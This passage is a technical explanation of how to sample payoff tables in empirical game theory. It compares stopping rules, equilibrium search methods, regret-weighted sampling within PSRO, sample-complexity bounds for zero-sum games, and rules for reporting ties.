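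A second version has no fixed candidate. It samples the whole table, solves it after each batch, and stops when some equilibrium has an upper bound on regret below ε. Wiedenbeck and colleagues compared it with two common habits: stopping when the equilibrium no longer changes, and stopping when every standard error is small. These are the results for their noisiest random games, with payoffs from 0 to 100 and ε = 0.5:

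| Stop when | Average samples per payoff | Average true regret |
|---|---|---|
| The equilibrium stops changing | 79 | 2.64 |
| The regret bound is below 0.5 | 94 | 0.93 |
| Every standard error is below 1 | 1,000 (the limit) | 0.52 |

A solution may stay the same between two batches only because the same early errors affect both. The bootstrap rule did much better with slightly more data, but its average regret was still above the target because a few wrongly accepted solutions had high regret.

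### Searching for a pure equilibrium

If each payoff takes a lot of work to evaluate but is nearly exact, the analyst can look for a pure equilibrium without evaluating every outcome. *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games* (Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) recommends minimum-regret-first search. For each outcome evaluated so far, the search records the largest known gain from one player switching strategy, which is a lower bound on the outcome's regret. It then picks the outcome with the lowest bound, evaluates one more switch from it, and updates the bounds. An outcome is confirmed once the search has evaluated every switch from it.

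In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the search might start where both players cooperate. Evaluating the row player's switch to Defect shows a gain of 2, so the search moves to that outcome. There, the column player gains 1 by also defecting, which leads to mutual defection. Neither player gains by switching from mutual defection, so this outcome is an equilibrium.

When payoffs are exact, confirming an outcome gives its exact regret. In random games with five players and ten strategies each, the search evaluated an average of 37% of the outcomes before it confirmed a pure equilibrium. In congestion games, where following best replies leads to an equilibrium, it needed to evaluate only 0.15% of them.

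Minimum-regret-first search works less well when payoffs are noisy, because it samples every outcome it visits the same number of times, even the obviously bad ones. Jordan and colleagues also propose information-gain search, which estimates each outcome's probability of having the lowest regret and samples where new data should change those probabilities most. Information-gain search beat an earlier method on a supply-chain game with 35 outcomes, but at the higher noise level, minimum-regret-first search with 30 samples per outcome did about as well.

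### Regret-weighted payoff sampling

Lanier and colleagues' method is for cases where the analyst can measure only a small part of a growing table, as in policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It works as follows:

1. Train several small neural networks on all the payoffs measured so far, and use their average prediction for each missing entry.
2. Create 32 versions of the game by leaving out some strategies and varying the predictions, then solve each one.
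3. Average each player's mixtures over the 32 solutions, and blend the result with a uniform mixture so that every strategy keeps some weight.
4. Score each missing entry by multiplying its row's weight, its column's weight and the disagreement between the networks.
5. Measure the entry with the highest score, but 15% of the time measure a random entry instead.

The method retrains the networks after each batch of measurements, and the final table combines measurements with predictions. The method averages the mixtures before multiplying them, so if one solution pairs Row 1 with Column 1 and another pairs Row 2 with Column 2, it also gives weight to Row 1 against Column 2 and Row 2 against Column 1. The analyst needs those entries to decide between the two solutions.

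The scoring rule doesn't guarantee low regret. It favours entries where used rows meet used columns, so some other entries relevant to regret may still be missing at the end. Once the entries it favours are complete, the analyst can calculate the optimistic certificate described earlier.

### The 2026 comparison

Lanier and colleagues tested the method inside PSRO on two 21×21 games with payoffs from 0 to 1. In the first, hidden quality numbers determine how well each strategy does. The second is Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides five soldiers among three battlefields. Each player's pool grew from 3 to 14 strategies over twelve iterations, and at each iteration the methods could measure 5% of the current table, with four simulator runs per entry. These are the average final regrets in the full game over 16 random seeds:

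| Method | Hidden qualities | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|
| Regret-weighted sampling | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Random entries, with the same kind of predictions | 0.058 | 0.162 |
| Minimum-regret-first search | 0.091 | 0.222 |
| Information-gain search | 0.113 | 0.276 |
| Random entries, one value for all missing ones | 0.113 | 0.293 |
| Every entry measured | 0.036 | 0.045 |

The 5% budgets add up to 256 simulator runs, about a third of the 784 runs needed to measure every entry. On the first game, the regret-weighted method's small lead over full measurement could be due to chance. On Colonel Blotto, full measurement was clearly better. The equilibrium there uses about twelve strategies per player, so most of the table is relevant.

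Replacing the single fill-in value with predictions accounts for 62% of the gain over the simplest random method, and choosing entries by score accounts for the other 38%. With predictions, even random sampling had lower average regret than minimum-regret-first search.

The first game also makes payoffs easier to predict, because the networks' inputs are calculated from the hidden qualities. In a smaller test with five seeds, Lanier and colleagues replaced those inputs with random numbers. The regret-weighted method's regret rose from 0.045 to 0.060, while that of minimum-regret-first search stayed at 0.053. Minimum-regret-first search also did better at low budgets when the pool was fixed, because the networks had no earlier iterations to learn from. The regret-weighted method therefore seems most useful when a pool is growing and the analyst can describe the strategies in a way that helps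 predict their payoffs.

Progressive sampling produced no useful measurements in this comparison because its published schedule starts with 294 samples per entry. On fixed 21×21 tables, it matched the regret-weighted method only when the sampling budget was 100 times the number of entries in the table.

### Why some sampling should be random

A rule that always measures the most promising entry can keep missing a good strategy. Suppose a program that wins 60% of its games loses its first three, which has a probability of 6.4%. If the analyst only samples the program with the best record, this one may never play again.

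Predictions can cause the same problem even without bad luck. Two programs may behave identically in the situations used to describe them but differently elsewhere. If the first is weak, the networks' predictions agree that the second is weak too, so its entries get low scores. Lanier and colleagues prove that any deterministic rule based only on the descriptions and past measurements can miss such a strategy. The proof requires a column that the rule never samples, so it applies when the budget is too small to sample every strategy in the pool.

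Random sampling eventually reaches every entry. It made little difference in the tests, where none of the games contained such a trap. Measuring one entry at a time on Colonel Blotto gave a regret of 0.073 without random choices and 0.078 when 15% of the choices were random. Measuring all the relevant entries is another safeguard, because it tests every strategy against the ones the opponent uses.

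### How many samples a zero-sum game needs

Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff worked out how the number of samples depends on the particular game. Their main result is for 2×2 zero-sum games with a single, mixed equilibrium. If the rows are (a, b) and (c, d), three quantities matter:

- D = a − b − c + d.
- Δ is the smallest difference between two payoffs in the same row or column.
- g comes from the smaller of the two differences within rows and the smaller of the two within columns. It is the larger of these two numbers.

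Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, finding strategies with regret of at most ε takes

min{1/ε², max{1/Δ², g²/(ε²D²)}} · ln(1/δ)

samples. No method can do better, and Maiti and colleagues give one that achieves this. The 1/Δ² term is the cost of finding out which payoffs are larger, and the term after it is the cost of estimating the probabilities accurately enough. The 1/ε² term is an upper limit, because with that many samples the 2τ theorem already guarantees low regret.

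For the game [[h, 0], [0, 1]] with ε = 0.001, leaving out the same factors and ln(1/δ), the formula gives:

| h | Finding the order | Estimating the probabilities | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 8,300 | 8,300 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 98 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100 million | 0.01 | 1 million |

When h is 0.01, almost all the effort goes into finding out whether h is positive, but when h is 0.0001, the analyst can reach the target regret with a hundredth of the samples needed to learn its sign.

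Finding strategies whose payoff against each other is close to the game's value takes fewer samples than finding strategies with low regret. If the two players' probabilities are off by x and y, that payoff differs from the value by Dxy, which is tiny when both errors are small. For this goal, the term g²/(ε²D²) becomes 1/(ε|D|), which is 500 instead of 250,000 when h = 1. An analyst who checks only this payoff could stop sampling long before either player's regret is low.

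For games with more rows but still two columns, Maiti and colleagues show that finding the support can take about 1/G² samples, where G is a rescaled version of the smallest shortfall of an unused row. In the small game from the first section, G is 0.25. But their method also keeps sampling until it can rank all the payoffs within a column or reaches the 1/ε² limit. Rows 2 and 3 of that game tie against Left, so the method would sample up to the limit, even though the tie doesn't affect the support. Maiti and colleagues leave games with more rows and columns as an open problem.

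The choice is simpler when the equilibrium is pure. *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for zero-sum games of any size. The number of samples it needs is within logarithmic factors of a lower bound that depends only on the payoffs in the equilibrium's row and column.

### When to stop and report a tie

Because sampling can't order two payoffs that are exactly equal, the analyst should decide beforehand on the smallest difference, d, that would matter. Using an interval for the difference that stays valid under repeated checks, there are three cases:

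- If the interval excludes zero, the order is settled.
- If it includes zero and lies entirely between −d and d, the analyst stops and reports a tie.
- Otherwise, the analyst keeps sampling, and reports the comparison as unresolved if the budget runs out.

Sampling always ends under this rule if the budget is large enough. Once the interval extends less than d/2 on either side of the estimate, it must either exclude zero or fit between −d and d. This takes on the order of 1/d² samples, even for an exact tie.

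The right d depends on what the solution is for. If only regret matters, near-ties aren't worth many runs. Lanier and colleagues saw this on the network-security simulator Cyberwheel, where the noise was larger than the differences between payoffs. Every method that had enough runs to measure any entries ended up with almost the same low regret. If the equilibrium weights will be published as a ranking, the report has to show any ties, because a tie may decide who comes first.

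Suppose an analyst studying the matrix [[h, 0], [0, 1]] chooses d = 0.02. The interval for h runs from −0.005 to 0.015, and the other entries are known exactly. The analyst can stop measuring and report that the value is between 0 and 0.015 and that the column player chooses Left at least 98.5% of the time. The probability of Row 1 could still be anything from 0 to 1, so the report should give that range instead of the solver's figure.
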